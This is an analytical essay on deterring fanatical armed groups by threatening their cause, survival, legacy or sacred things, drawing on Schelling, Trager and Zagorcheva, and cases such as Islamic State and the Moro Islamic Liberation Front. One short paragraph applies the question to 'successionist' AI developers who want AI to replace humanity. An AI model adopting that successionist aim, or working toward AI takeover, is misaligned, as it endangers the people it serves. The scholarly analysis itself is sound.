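# Deterring fanatics by threatening their cause, legacy and group survival

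## What it means to threaten a cause instead of a life

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the person considering it expect to end up worse off. States use armies and nuclear weapons to deter one another, and courts use prison to deter crime. Most deterrent threats are to life, liberty or property, and they work on people who want to keep those things.

A fanatic is someone who values a cause far above life, liberty and property. The cause is the outcome a group exists to achieve, such as an independent homeland or the departure of a foreign army, not the group itself. Fanatics can be rational, but the usual threats do little to deter them. For example, someone who plans to die in an attack has already accepted the worst that a court or an air force can do.

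Someone willing to die for a cause may still be afraid that an attack will harm it. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, who fought for an independent Tamil homeland, carried out 76 of the 315 suicide attacks that the political scientist Pape, in *Dying to win*, counted worldwide between 1980 and 2003. If a Tiger bomber had expected an attack to put that homeland out of reach, the same commitment that made the bomber willing to die would have been a reason not to attack. Value-based deterrence tries to use such commitment to prevent an act by threatening whatever the actor prizes most, which need not be life or freedom.

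The idea is about as old as modern deterrence theory. The economist Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that anyone who wants to exploit a power to hurt "needs to know what an adversary treasures and what scares him". The American think tank NIPP (2025) calls this "tailoring" and says policymakers should learn how an opponent's religion, ideology, goals and view of risk and cost shape its decisions.

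### Deterrence, compellence, punishment and denial

Schelling began by distinguishing coercion from brute force. An army using brute force takes what it wants, and only the enemy's strength matters. Coercion depends on the enemy's wishes. The coercer threatens harm that the enemy can avoid by complying, so the enemy must have a choice and something it would hate to lose. A driver can bully another driver at a crossroads by threatening a crash, but, as Schelling put it, the threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". Much of the argument about fanatics is over whether they are equally immune to threats.

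Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence keeps someone from starting something. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), a guide for military officers, gives the everyday example of a sign outside a house that warns burglars of an alarm. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means using threats to make someone start or stop doing something. In 1956, for example, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt the military operations they began after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal.

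Compellence is harder than deterrence. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five empirical studies, which concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. One reason, which Schelling explained at length in *The Art of Commitment*, is that compliance is visible. The Soviet Union could be deterred from invading Western Europe without losing face, because it could always claim it had never meant to invade, but it could not claim that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. Losing face would presumably matter more to a movement that depends on its reputation for defiance than to most governments, which is a reason to expect threats to work better against a new kind of attack than against a campaign already under way.

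A state can deter an act by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm something the actors value if they carry out the act. During the Cold War, for example, the United States threatened to strike Moscow if the Soviet Union struck Washington. Deterrence by denial means making the act look unlikely to succeed, as reinforced cockpit doors do for hijacking.

Denial and threats to a cause both leave a group further from what it wants, but at different points. Denial makes the attack itself fail, as when a cockpit door keeps hijackers out. With a threat to the cause, the attack may succeed, but the group suffers a loss afterwards. For example, the state may respond to a bombing by sending money and weapons to the government the bombers are fighting. In *Deterring Terrorism*, the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) therefore treat such threats as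 a type of punishment that puts political goals at risk instead of life or liberty.

### What deterrence by punishment requires

Trager and Zagorcheva set five conditions for deterrence by punishment to work.

1. The adversary understands the threat, including which act will bring the harm.
2. Costs and benefits influence the adversary's decision to a sufficient degree.
3. The deterrer can hold at risk something the adversary values. To hold a thing at risk is to be able to damage it and to make the damage depend on what the adversary does.
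4. The adversary values that thing more than the expected gain from acting, which is the worth of success discounted by the chance of failure.
5. The adversary believes both the threat of harm and the promise of restraint.

Deterrence by denial also requires conditions 1 and 2. The other three apply only to punishment, and each takes an unusual form when the threat is to a cause.

Schelling regarded hostages as the purest case of the power to hurt, and Biddle explains why: once the captor kills the hostage, the other side has no reason to give way. A cause can be a hostage in this sense only while the group believes it can still be won. If members think it is already lost, or that the state will ruin it whatever they do, the threat gives them no reason to hold back.

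Threats of prison or death usually fail against fanatics on condition 4, because they set a small loss against a large expected gain. When the state threatens the cause instead, an attack that would advance the cause becomes unattractive if the reprisal would set it back further. But Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, draws on Gary Schaub's work to point out that some actors do not regard inaction as neutral. A group that thinks its people are suffering under occupation loses something every month it waits, so the threatened loss has to exceed both the expected gain from attacking and the loss from waiting.

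Deterrence requires a promise of restraint as well as a threat. Schelling's example was a guard who calls out "One more step and I shoot". The warning can deter only if the intruder also believes the unspoken half, "And if you stop I won't". Wilner doubts that the United States could have given al-Qaeda any such assurance after 2001. It had vowed to crush the organisation, so al-Qaeda's leaders had little reason to think that stopping their attacks would end the hunt for them. The threat itself must also be believable, and for Trager and Zagorcheva this depends partly on the deterrer's own interests. Over the long run, carrying out the threat must not leave a state worse off than letting the attack pass.

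All this assumes that there is some outcome both sides prefer to doing their worst to each other. Whether one exists depends on how strongly the group is motivated and which interests it shares with the state.

### The claim that nobody can deter terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials and scholars concluded that these conditions could not hold for terrorists. President George W. Bush said at West Point in June 2002 that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens" to defend (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002). He was blunter in his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (Bush, 2006): "They cannot be deterred--but they will be defeated." In 2003 the journalist Fareed Zakaria, quoted by Wilner, asked how anyone could deter a person "who is willing, indeed eager,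 to die".

Trager and Zagorcheva find three separate arguments in this literature: that terrorists are irrational and so do not respond to incentives, that they are so highly motivated that no penalty is large enough to deter them, and that they are impossible to find, leaving a state no "return address" to retaliate against. Trager and Zagorcheva add that calling terrorists "fanatical" usually conflates the arguments about irrationality and motivation. These are worth separating because a highly motivated attacker does weigh the penalty, but decides to accept it.

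Bush argued in 2006 that terrorists could not be deterred because they "have no borders to protect or capital to defend". Their fanaticism cannot have been his decisive reason. Earlier in the same speech he recalled that NSC-68, a Truman administration directive, had described the Soviet Union as "animated by a new fanatic faith", and the United States went on to deter the Soviet Union for forty years. The Soviet case does not settle much about suicide bombers, since the Soviet leadership had a country to lose and gave every sign of wanting to keep it.

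Pape gives the starkest version of the argument from motivation, warning that future attackers may be equally ready to die and so "not deterred by fear of punishment or of anything else". If fear of anything else really cannot deter them, value-based deterrence fails too, because a state has nothing left to threaten.

### Why the charge of irrationality fails

Pape's data are among the best evidence that suicide terrorism is a calculated method. Of the 315 attacks in his database, 301 belonged to large, coherent political or military campaigns. He found that the sponsors of each campaign were trying to make a democratic power withdraw from territory they claimed. Religion was rarely the root cause, and the Tamil Tigers, who used the method more than anyone else, were Marxist-Leninists hostile to religion. Excluding 11 September, the average suicide attack was also twelve times deadlier than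 other forms of terrorism.

These findings seem to conflict with the phrase "or of anything else". People who organise a campaign to drive out an army presumably care whether the army leaves. If a state could make withdrawal less likely each time they attacked, they would have something to fear.

The choice of targets also suggests that terrorists respond to obstacles. Some analysts think that the bombers of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 picked them partly because American buildings in Africa were less well protected than those in the Middle East. Wilner describes a similar pattern in aviation. After airports began to stop box cutters and look for shoe bombs like the one Richard Reid carried in 2001, the plotters of 2006 turned to liquid explosives in baby bottles and other containers. He is unsure whether this counts as successful deterrence, reasonably, because the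 plotters changed their method but kept their aim. Still, people who ignored obstacles would not have changed their method.

Deterrence does not need much rationality. Trager and Zagorcheva quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1979 that "much less than full rationality is needed" for the main lines of the theory to hold. Governments deter one another without being fully rational. The theory does need condition 2, that costs and benefits influence the decision enough.

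The reply concerns organisations. Trager and Zagorcheva say that not every individual who takes part in terrorism need have ordered goals and a strategy, and Pape's figures describe the campaigns behind the attackers more than the attackers' own minds. The reply may not apply to someone who acts alone, with no leaders to do the calculating.

A rational group is not necessarily deterrable. Wilner cites Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who argue that equally rational actors can differ in how they value outcomes and how much risk they accept. A rational group that values its cause above everything else may consider the threat of prison carefully and attack anyway. Showing that fanatics are rational therefore does not refute the argument that they are too motivated to be deterred. Refuting it requires a threat to something the group values more than its members' lives.

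### Four things a fanatic can lose

*Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024), a review of two decades of research, names several things that armed groups value and that a state could try to influence, including popularity, prestige, social, political and religious legitimacy, cohesion, leadership and safe haven. The list should also include the cause itself, which is central for Trager and Zagorcheva, and the places and objects that a group holds holy. These fall fairly well into four kinds.

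The most direct target is the success of the cause. A state can threaten to make the group's goal harder to reach if the group attacks, for instance by turning a local war against it. Trager and Zagorcheva describe groups that give in to such threats as acting "out of fear for their cause".

Group survival is a separate matter. It covers leaders, cohesion and safe havens, and is distinct from the survival of individual members. Schelling's example is the bombing of London in 1940, which terrified the people under it but which Churchill experienced mainly as disruption and lost work. A few casualties were not going to change his decisions. Leaders of an armed movement may see their followers' deaths in much the same way and still dread the end of the movement.

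Sacred things are places, objects or principles that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefit. Threats against them are ancient. Schelling quotes Herodotus on the Persians, who told their envoys to promise certain Ionian cities that no one would burn their houses or temples if they abandoned their allies.

The remaining kind of threat is to reputation and legacy. A person who is ready to die may still care a lot about how others will remember the death. This kind also includes delegitimisation, which means undermining the moral or religious justification a group gives for its violence.

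It is useful to distinguish between a group's cause, legacy and survival because the same action can damage one and help another. An air raid that kills many fighters may endanger the group's survival, but it can also bring the group sympathy and recruits, and some groups attack in order to provoke such a raid. An analyst who knows only that a group "does not fear death" cannot tell whether a given threat will deter the group or encourage it.

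The question now also arises for AI developers who are successionists, meaning they think AI should take over from humanity even if humans then die out. They may care more about that outcome than about their own lives or freedom. Most of the evidence on deterring fanatics comes from armed movements and states, so any conclusions about these developers must be inferred from rather different cases.

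## Finding out what a group cannot bear to lose

The National Research Council's *Discouraging Terrorism* (2002) began in October 2001, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked the Council for a list of "what terrorists value". The government wanted to know what it could threaten or offer in order to deter them. The Council appointed a panel of eleven, chaired by the sociologist Neil Smelser, that included Schelling and the political scientist Martha Crenshaw. They finished in four months and used no classified material.

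The panel decided it would be irresponsible to "spin out a list" of terrorists' values with a threat to match each one. Terrorists are secretive and have little interest in explaining themselves. Outsiders can infer something about their values from their statements and targets, but the panel considered such inferences indirect and often speculative. A group's values also shift with the opportunities it sees, its leaders' outlook, the opinions of people whose support it wants, and its enemies' behaviour. A threat is part of that behaviour, so it may change the values it relies on.

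The panel said that terrorists in general value their families, comrades, organisations, weapons, money and way of life. They also value their own lives, unless they have decided for themselves that salvation or the cause justifies suicide. The panel added "their vision of the future" and quoted the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman, who wrote that all terrorists "live in the future", at the point when they will have defeated their enemies. Religious groups, according to Hoffman, believe that God has decreed this victory and take it for granted. That makes the vision hard to threaten, because people who are certain of winning may believe that an enemy can delay them but not that it can make them lose.

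The panel concluded that direct threats could be "only somewhat effective". A state cannot threaten a specific penalty for an attack it has not imagined. Terrorists may disbelieve a threat, take it as a provocation, or decide that the attack is worth the punishment. It may also be unclear whom to threaten in a scattered network, since the leaders may not fully control their forces. The panel therefore recommended working partly through third parties whom the terrorists trust more.

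These are good reasons not to write one list for all terrorists, but they are weaker objections to studying one group at one time. The panel did not think deterrence was hopeless. It suggested that the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda, might have tried to discourage an attack on the United States if they had believed it would end their rule.

### Different people in a network value different things

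DARPA also put the question to researchers at RAND, an American think tank, who did produce a list. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, Davis and Jenkins (2002) divided the al-Qaeda network into roles and asked what people in each role value. The table gives their answers for six roles, with one of the measures they proposed for each.

| Role | What they hold dear | A measure the United States might take |
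|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Power; the cause; family, tribe and brotherhood | Convince them that attacking the United States harms the cause |
| Foot soldiers | The cause; excitement; family, tribe and brotherhood | Raise the risk that missions fail |
| Financiers | The cause; wealth, power and life; family, tribe and brotherhood | Take their wealth, imprison or dishonour them |
| State supporters | Power; their own political goals | Impose sanctions or carry out selected strikes |
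| Sympathetic populations | Survival; the cause; bitterness and blame | Offer hope through aid and a peace process |
| Religious leaders | Power and status; personal and family welfare | Discredit them or cut off their funds |

Davis and Jenkins thought most of these entries too straightforward to explain, and the table is best read as informed guesswork. The entry for religious leaders, for instance, oddly omits the cause. But dividing a network into its parts, as the table does, prevents the common mistake of treating it as one person. Davis and Jenkins answered "Of course not" to the question of whether anyone can deter al-Qaeda, then pointed out that it was a bad question. Bin Laden may have felt he had nothing to lose, but some of the men who paid for his operations lived comfortably, with families and reputations to protect. Davis and Jenkins recommended always asking whom a given effort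 might influence, under what circumstances, and to do or refrain from what.

The evidence that this approach works is thin. START's *Threatening what the terrorists and their supporters hold dear* (2012), a review by a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, scored the empirical support for the idea at 1, lower than its scores for ideas on which several studies conflicted. It found only anecdotes about violent groups. In one, some radical clerics in Britain stopped preaching inflammatory sermons after the country outlawed glorifying terrorism in 2006. In another, Iran reduced its support for terrorism in the 1990s because it feared more American pressure. Both anecdotes are about supporters, who had positions or a country to lose, and don't show the leader of an armed group holding back out of fear for the cause.

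A better-supported finding from the same project is that deterrence is less effective when the adversary sees no benefit in restraint. START's *Descriptives* covers 183 hypotheses about influencing violent extremist groups, and this one was among the six with the strongest support. Fifty had no relevant evidence. An analyst therefore has to find out whether the group expects restraint to let it keep what it values.

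### A procedure for ranking values

An analyst can answer much of the panel's objection by studying a single group, dating the results and recording how weak each piece of evidence is. This takes four steps.

1. Collect the group's public statements, its choice of targets, any internal letters, and cases in which it gave up one thing to keep another.
2. Sort this evidence by role, keeping leaders, financiers, clerics, recruits and sympathisers apart.
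3. For each role, rank the things valued by asking what these people would give up for what.
4. Write down which events would change the ranking.

Public statements are the easiest evidence to find. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2010), in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists*, treated terrorists' preferences as the product of their values and beliefs. Nagata, Abbas and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Method Assessment of ISIL*, applied a similar method to Islamic State, the jihadist group that declared a caliphate in parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. They could not interview the group's leaders, so they marked every mention of a value, goal or grievance in interviews with 59 outside experts, about 270 statements. They separately did the same with leaders' own statements, internet postings and press articles. They then arranged the results in a hierarchy, with long-term strategic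 objectives at the top and the means of reaching them at the bottom. The hierarchy shows which aims serve which others, but not how much of one aim the leaders would sacrifice for another.

A group's choice of targets is harder to fake than its statements, because attacks require people and money. In a chapter of Wither and Mullins's *Combating Transnational Terrorism* (2016), James Howcroft explains that separatists tend to attack symbols of the enemy government, while groups that want to replace a regime often attack its security forces. But separatists also attack the police, so a bombed police station fits either aim. A group may also choose a target because it is unguarded.

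Internal letters are valuable because the writer is not addressing the enemy or the public, though he is still trying to persuade somebody. In 2005 American authorities published an intercepted letter from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second in command, to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its branch in Iraq. Al-Zawahiri criticised al-Zarqawi's brutality and warned that "more than half of this battle" was taking place in the media. The letter is good evidence that al-Zawahiri worried about Muslim opinion, but it is also evidence that al-Zarqawi worried about it less. Concluding only that "al-Qaeda values its reputation" would miss this disagreement.

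Past sacrifices are the most useful evidence for ranking what a group values, because they show the group choosing between two things it wanted. But each one shows only what the group preferred on that occasion, given the options it thought it had. A group that abandons a town may care little about it, or may have seen no way to hold it.

### Ends and means

A group may value something as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Money is usually a means, so a group that loses one source of it will look for another. To tell the two apart, an analyst can ask whether the group would still want the thing if it served no other purpose, and whether the group would accept a substitute. Nagata and colleagues add that means change to fit current resources and terrain, while higher objectives are relatively stable. Something a group drops as soon as conditions change was therefore probably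 a means, although groups can also abandon real ends under enough pressure.

None of the four kinds of evidence is enough on its own to establish what a group cannot bear to lose. A group's statements show how it justifies wanting something, but groups often describe useful things as holy. Its targets and sacrifices show how much it will give up for something, but people also give up a lot for tools they cannot do without. Letters are the most likely place to find leaders discussing something as a tool. Experiments on sacred values test the difference between sacred things and tools more directly, by offering people trades.

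The distinction matters because a group that loses a means only has to replace it. If the group cannot replace it, as with its only safe haven, threatening it may deter the group as much as threatening the cause itself.

Sometimes the stated cause is a means to keep fighting. Davis and Jenkins distinguish terrorists with practical political goals, who stop when they no longer need violence, from those driven by the action and passion. The second type may announce political goals, but they change them as needed to go on fighting. Davis and Jenkins considered bin Laden the second type. If they were right, a threat to his announced goals would have deterred him less than his speeches suggested.

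### Islamic State in its own words

On 31 July 2016 Islamic State published an unsigned article, "Why We Hate You and Why We Fight You", in *Dabiq*, its English-language magazine. *The Islamic State Explains Why It Hates The West* (Orton, 2016) reproduces the text. The writer gave six reasons, in this order: Western disbelief in Islam, secular and liberal societies, atheism, insults to Islam, the killing of Muslims, and the invasion of Muslim lands. The writer called foreign policy "secondary" and said the hatred would continue even if the bombing stopped. The fighting would end only if Westerners converted or paid jizya, a tax on non-Muslims under Muslim rule. Otherwise they could hope for a temporary truce at most.

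This list may not reflect the group's real priorities. Researchers at ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, observe that this issue of *Dabiq* was aimed at the group's enemies more than earlier issues were. A group that wants its enemies to despair has a motive to tell them that neither concessions nor threats will work, whether or not that is true. The Tony Blair Institute's *In Their Own Words* (2016) nevertheless treated the order of the list alone as proof of which reasons the group considered most significant.

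The writer conceded that Islamic State might suspend its attacks on the West "to focus on the closer and more immediate threats". This concession is more informative because it does not support the boast. It suggests that the leaders ranked defending their own territory above attacks abroad, at least for a time.

The group's targets are evidence of its aims as well as its methods. Howcroft thinks its filmed killings of captured Iraqi soldiers helped demoralise the army, which made them useful for taking territory. Its attacks on churches and cultural centres are harder to explain as a means of taking territory, and he links them to a further aim of wiping out other religious and ethnic groups.

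The magazine was named after Dabiq, a village in northern Syria where, according to a prophecy, Muslim and Christian armies would fight a battle that heralds the end of the world. The group captured the village in the summer of 2014 and then released a video daring its enemies to come. Sly and Zakaria (2016) reported in *ISIS flees village where it prophesied doomsday battle* that the last defenders left without a fight when a small force of Syrian rebels with Turkish and American support advanced in October 2016. Yet anyone reading the propaganda in 2014 might have concluded that the group would give up almost anything before Dabiq.

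The Soufan Center's *The Islamic State After Dabiq and Mosul* presents the retreat from Dabiq as pragmatism in a group with an apocalyptic reputation. The history of the prophecy supports that reading, since according to Brookings' *Apocalypse delayed*, the group did not emphasise it until 2014, when it was already taking territory nearby. But an Islamic State fighter offered another explanation in The Washington Post's *The ISIS apocalypse has been postponed* (2016). He implied that the prophecy concerned Western troops, so losing the village to Syrian rebels was no defeat. On this account, the group had sacrificed nothing sacred. The retreat shows that the leaders valued the village less than the propaganda suggested, but it leaves open how much they valued the prophecy.

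Followers' objectives need to be ranked separately from their leaders'. Nagata and colleagues reconstructed four strategic objectives for the leaders of Islamic State: to establish a caliphate, govern it, spread Islamic law worldwide and restore the glory of Sunni Islam. For followers, they found humanitarian, religious and personal fulfilment. *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of the Islamic State* (Siebert, von Winterfeldt and John, 2015) reports that internet material revealed many more personal objectives than expert interviews did, including power, money and self-respect. According to the University of Bayreuth's *Ziele des IS*, some young Western men went home disappointed. For such a recruit, the caliphate was partly a means to personal ends, and its ruin would presumably have hurt him less than being made to look foolish.

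Others would have felt the caliphate's ruin deeply. The same issue of *Dabiq* carried an article under the name of a Finnish convert who had moved to the caliphate with her family. Her son died there four months later, and she called his death a blessing. Islamic State chose to print her story, so it cannot represent recruits in general. If it was sincere, though, a threat to the caliphate would have deterred her far more than a threat to her family's lives.

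A cautious ranking of what the leaders valued in mid-2016 would put the caliphate and its territory first, attacks on the West below them, and the village of Dabiq lower than its fame implied. The evidence for ranking territory above foreign attacks is one sentence of propaganda, and a single internal letter could reverse that order.

### When the ranking changes

By October 2016 the ranking already needed revision. Islamic State had lost four important towns since January, and Iraqi forces were about to attack Mosul, its main city in Iraq. The Los Angeles Times' *Syrian rebels deal symbolic blow to Islamic State* (2016) describes commanders telling followers to go back to car bombs and assassinations until the group could rise again. They had apparently begun to put the group's survival ahead of its territory. A threat to take that territory might have worried them in 2014, but it would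 have had much less force in 2016, when they expected to lose it anyway.

Many formal models leave out this kind of change. *In the Opponent's Shoes*, by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, points out that most models of terrorists' choices assume constant and ordered preferences. Repeating the whole exercise at intervals partly remedies this, and *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies* proposes a method for comparing one organisation's objectives over time. Its comparison of al-Qaeda, Islamic State and Hezbollah also found that al-Qaeda and Islamic State had recently started to encourage small attacks in the West.

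Individuals can change too. Davis and Jenkins noted that even killers sometimes retire, and that a leader who refuses an approach today may accept one later, though they thought this very unlikely for bin Laden. For Islamic State, Nagata and colleagues suggested watching how it spoke about neighbouring Arab governments. Softer condemnation might mean its leaders were growing worried about the group's survival.

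## Working out whether a threat to the cause can deter

An analyst who knows what a group values still has to work out whether threatening it will deter the group. This means comparing what the group expects to gain by acting with the loss it expects from the threat, and asking whether the group would avoid that loss by holding back.

### Matching the threat to the group

Trager and Zagorcheva sort groups by two properties. The first is strength of motivation, meaning how far a group values its political goals above nonpolitical ends such as life, liberty, property and social standing. The second is whether the deterring state, or a government it influences, could accommodate any of those political goals. Both are matters of degree, but splitting each in two gives four types of group.

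| | The state could accommodate some of the group's goals | The two sides' aims are exactly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker motivation** | Threaten life, liberty and property; make attacks look likely to fail | Threaten life, liberty and property; make attacks look likely to fail |
| **Strong motivation** | Threaten the group's political goals and offer to spare or partly grant them; make attacks look likely to fail | Expect temporary deterrence at most; make attacks look likely to fail; use force |

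Denial appears in every cell because an attack that will probably fail is a poor means to any end. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend ordinary punishment for weakly motivated people, whatever their aims. Many of these people are supporters, not fighters. After a large attack, for example, a government can sometimes find out who paid for it by concentrating its investigators on the case. Trager and Zagorcheva think it should do so even when the case alone does not justify the expense, because the example may deter other financiers.

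Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva reserve threats to the cause for strongly motivated groups that have at least one goal the state could live with. They think most armed groups fit this description for the United States. The State Department listed 42 foreign terrorist organisations when they wrote, and the great majority cared most about a local conflict. The Tamil Tigers and the Sri Lankan government may have wanted exactly opposite things, but the United States had much less at stake in their war. It could threaten to help defeat the Tigers if they worked with al-Qaeda, and offer to stay out if they did not. The same group may therefore have a goal that one state could live with and another could not.

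A concession helps deterrence only if the state can take it back. Releasing prisoners strengthens a group and gives the state no leverage over it, since highly motivated members do not fear being captured again. A yearly grant to the group's home region does give the state leverage, because it can stop paying. Either kind of concession may encourage other groups to demand the same.

Trager and Zagorcheva hold that no state can deter a strongly motivated group whose aims are exactly opposed to its own. Threats to life and property will not stop such a group, so the state can only threaten the group's political goals. But if the two sides rank every possible outcome in opposite order, the state already wants to do anything that would hurt the group's cause, and would do it even if the group held back. The group knows this, so it has no reason to hold back. Schelling wrote that such enemies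 "would just proceed to hurt and frustrate each other".

Two sides can hate each other without having exactly opposed interests. A state loses money and soldiers when it retaliates, so it may prefer an uneasy quiet. If the group also prefers quiet, because a fight would set back its cause, the two sides share an interest even if they agree on nothing else. Deterrence is hardest against groups that a state would rather destroy, despite the losses, than leave alone. For the United States, Trager and Zagorcheva put only certain parts of the al-Qaeda network in this category.

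### A test with invented numbers

A simple example with invented numbers shows what a threat to the cause has to achieve. Suppose a group cares only about its cause, thinks the cause has a 40 percent chance of eventually winning, and is considering an attack.

- The attack has a chance *s* of succeeding, and success would raise the cause's prospects by *g* percentage points.
- The state will retaliate with chance *c*, and retaliation would lower the cause's prospects by *L* points.

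On average, the attack advances the cause by *s* × *g* points and retaliation sets it back by *c* × *L* points. The threat deters the group when *cL* is greater than *sg*.

Suppose the attack has a 50 percent chance of succeeding and would add 4 points, while retaliation has a 30 percent chance and would take away 10. The expected gain is 2 points and the expected loss is 3, so the group does better by holding back. The table changes one assumption at a time.

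| Situation | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Yes |
| Retaliation is half as likely | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 | No |
| The cause has only a 1 percent chance | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1 at most | No |
| Retaliation wins recruits worth 5 points | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.3 × −5 = −1.5 | No, it encourages the attack |

With these figures, the threat works only if the group thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20 percent. If its cause has only a 1 percent chance of success, the group can lose at most one percentage point, so even the certain destruction of the cause would not outweigh an expected gain of two. A group with almost no hope of success is therefore hard to deter by threatening its cause, however much it loves that cause.

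The result of the test does not depend on how devoted the group is to its cause. If victory is worth *V* to the group, the gain from attacking is *V* times *sg* and the loss is *V* times *cL*, so *V* cancels when the two are compared.

Threats to life and liberty carry less and less weight as a member's devotion grows, while a threat to the cause remains as large as it was. For a half-hearted member, a prison sentence might weigh as much as a loss of 3 points in the cause's prospects, which is enough to outweigh an expected gain of 2. For a fanatic, it might weigh only as much as a hundredth of a point.

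Trager and Zagorcheva go further, arguing that highly motivated terrorists hate to run even small risks to their political goals, so strong motivation magnifies the effect of threatening those goals. In the test, when the attack and the threat bear on the same goal, devotion magnifies the gain from attacking just as much as the threatened loss, so their claim fails. It holds when the attack serves a lesser goal. For example, three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) were arrested in Colombia in 2001 on suspicion of training a Marxist rebel group. Trager and Zagorcheva doubt that the IRA had taken up the cause of revolution in Colombia, and suppose that it was trading its expertise for something useful at home. If Britain or the United States had threatened to set back the IRA's cause in Ireland in response, greater devotion to that cause would have made the threat stronger.

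### What the numbers leave out

The chance of retaliation used in the test has to be the increase that attacking causes. Suppose the group expects a 30 percent chance of a crushing reprisal if it attacks, and a 20 percent chance of the same blow if it stays quiet. Attacking adds only 10 percentage points of risk, so the expected loss falls to 1 point and the threat fails. When the two sides' aims are exactly opposed, the state will strike whenever it can, so attacking adds no risk. Deterrence therefore requires a shared interest, which here means that the state must prefer, at least slightly, to leave a quiet group alone.

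A concession to a nearly hopeless movement may strengthen a later threat by giving the movement something to lose, provided the state can still withdraw the concession. If a state lets the movement's chance of success rise from 1 percent to 15, it can then threaten to take 10 points away, which was impossible before.

A state can lower the cause's prospects without finding every member of the group. It can pressure the government the group is fighting into refusing concessions, support rival groups, or restrict travel and fund-raising. Trager and Zagorcheva think threats of force are most useful when force would disrupt a group but could not easily destroy it. A state that could easily destroy the group would have little reason to offer restraint.

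A state's limited resources can also weaken its threat. If two groups attack together and the state can pursue only one, each may think retaliation half as likely, which in the example is enough to make the threat fail. Trager and Zagorcheva propose that the state announce it will concentrate on whichever group proves more dangerous, which gives each a reason to be a little less violent than the other. They admit that this would be hard in practice, and it presumably requires both groups to have a fair idea of how the state ranks them.

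The test also compares attacking with waiting, and assumes that the group loses nothing by waiting. A group that loses 1.5 points by waiting would attack even in the starting case, because deterring it would take a threatened loss of more than 3.5 points and the threatened loss is only 3. The test uses averages, which suit a long campaign of many attacks better than a single attempt that would decide everything. A single attempt of that kind needs a different version of the test.

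All these quantities are the group's own estimates, which an analyst cannot measure precisely and should not pretend to. The analyst should instead ask which estimate the answer depends on, and whether the evidence puts it clearly above or below the threshold at which the threat would deter.

### Threatening a plot in its early stages

Plots take time, and a state can threaten retaliation for any stage of one. In Hamburg, Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting for the attacks of 11 September 2001 as early as 1996. Over the next five years he and his associates arranged money, visas, housing and flying lessons, and chose their targets. Trager and Zagorcheva advise states to threaten retaliation for the early stages, even though these are often the hardest to detect.

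Their reason is that a plot is least likely to succeed when it begins. Suppose a new plot has a 10 percent chance of ending in a successful attack, and that success would again be worth 4 points. The expected gain is 0.4 points, so a punishment that would set the cause back 10 points deters the plotters if they see more than a 4 percent chance of it. Once the plot has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, they must see more than a 20 percent chance of the same punishment to be deterred. Someone willing to die in an attack that was sure to succeed may still be unwilling to begin one that might fail.

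This works only if the state punishes preparations for an attack. If it retaliates only after a completed attack, plotters who are just starting can discount the punishment as heavily as the gain, because a plot that collapses leads to neither.

A harder problem is that many early steps look innocent, since most people who apply for visas or learn to fly are not planning an attack. A state that punished a whole movement because a few sympathisers took flying lessons would often be wrong, and the movement would learn that holding back did not protect it. A better trigger for punishment is an early step that is easy to recognise and hard to excuse, such as letting another group run training camps on one's territory.

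### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Trager and Zagorcheva tested their argument on the case of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed movement seeking self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines. Its training camps were part of the dispute. The group had opened its main base, Camp Abubakar, to foreign jihadists at Osama bin Laden's request, and in the 1990s it opened three more camps for foreigners. Members of Jemaah Islamiah, the Southeast Asian group behind the 2002 Bali bombing, trained recruits there.

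The front was strongly motivated. In 2000 President Joseph Estrada ordered an all-out offensive, and in July the army overran Camp Abubakar, but the front went on fighting. The offensive drove 90,000 civilians from their homes and apparently pushed the front into an alliance with communist rebels. But the front's core aims were local. The Philippine government seemed willing to grant some of them, and the United States had little stake in the matter.

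After 11 September 2001 the two governments threatened to put the front on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fund-raising abroad. In 2003 the American ambassador also warned that the front would lose $30 million that Congress had set aside for its area unless it cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah. Trager and Zagorcheva think other threats were probably made in private.

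The front's leaders could also see what had happened to Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group in the same region that lived mainly by kidnapping. From January to July 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers fought it in Operation Balikatan. They killed several hundred of its members and pacified Basilan, the island where it was strongest. But most of the leaders survived, and the violence moved to another island. The soldiers had also hoped to free three hostages, but two of the hostages died. The front's leaders could learn from the operation that the two governments were able to hurt them, while the governments could learn that force alone would probably not defeat the front.

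In November 2002 the front promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later helped the Philippine army with intelligence and even operational support against Abu Sayyaf and a kidnapping gang that had broken away from the front. In December 2004 the two sides agreed on rules for a joint action group they had set up in 2002.

Trager and Zagorcheva chose this case carefully, because when a group does nothing, it is usually hard to know whether a threat stopped it or it never wanted to act. The front had worked with al-Qaeda before, so it evidently saw some benefit in that, and it changed course after the threats against it became much more serious.

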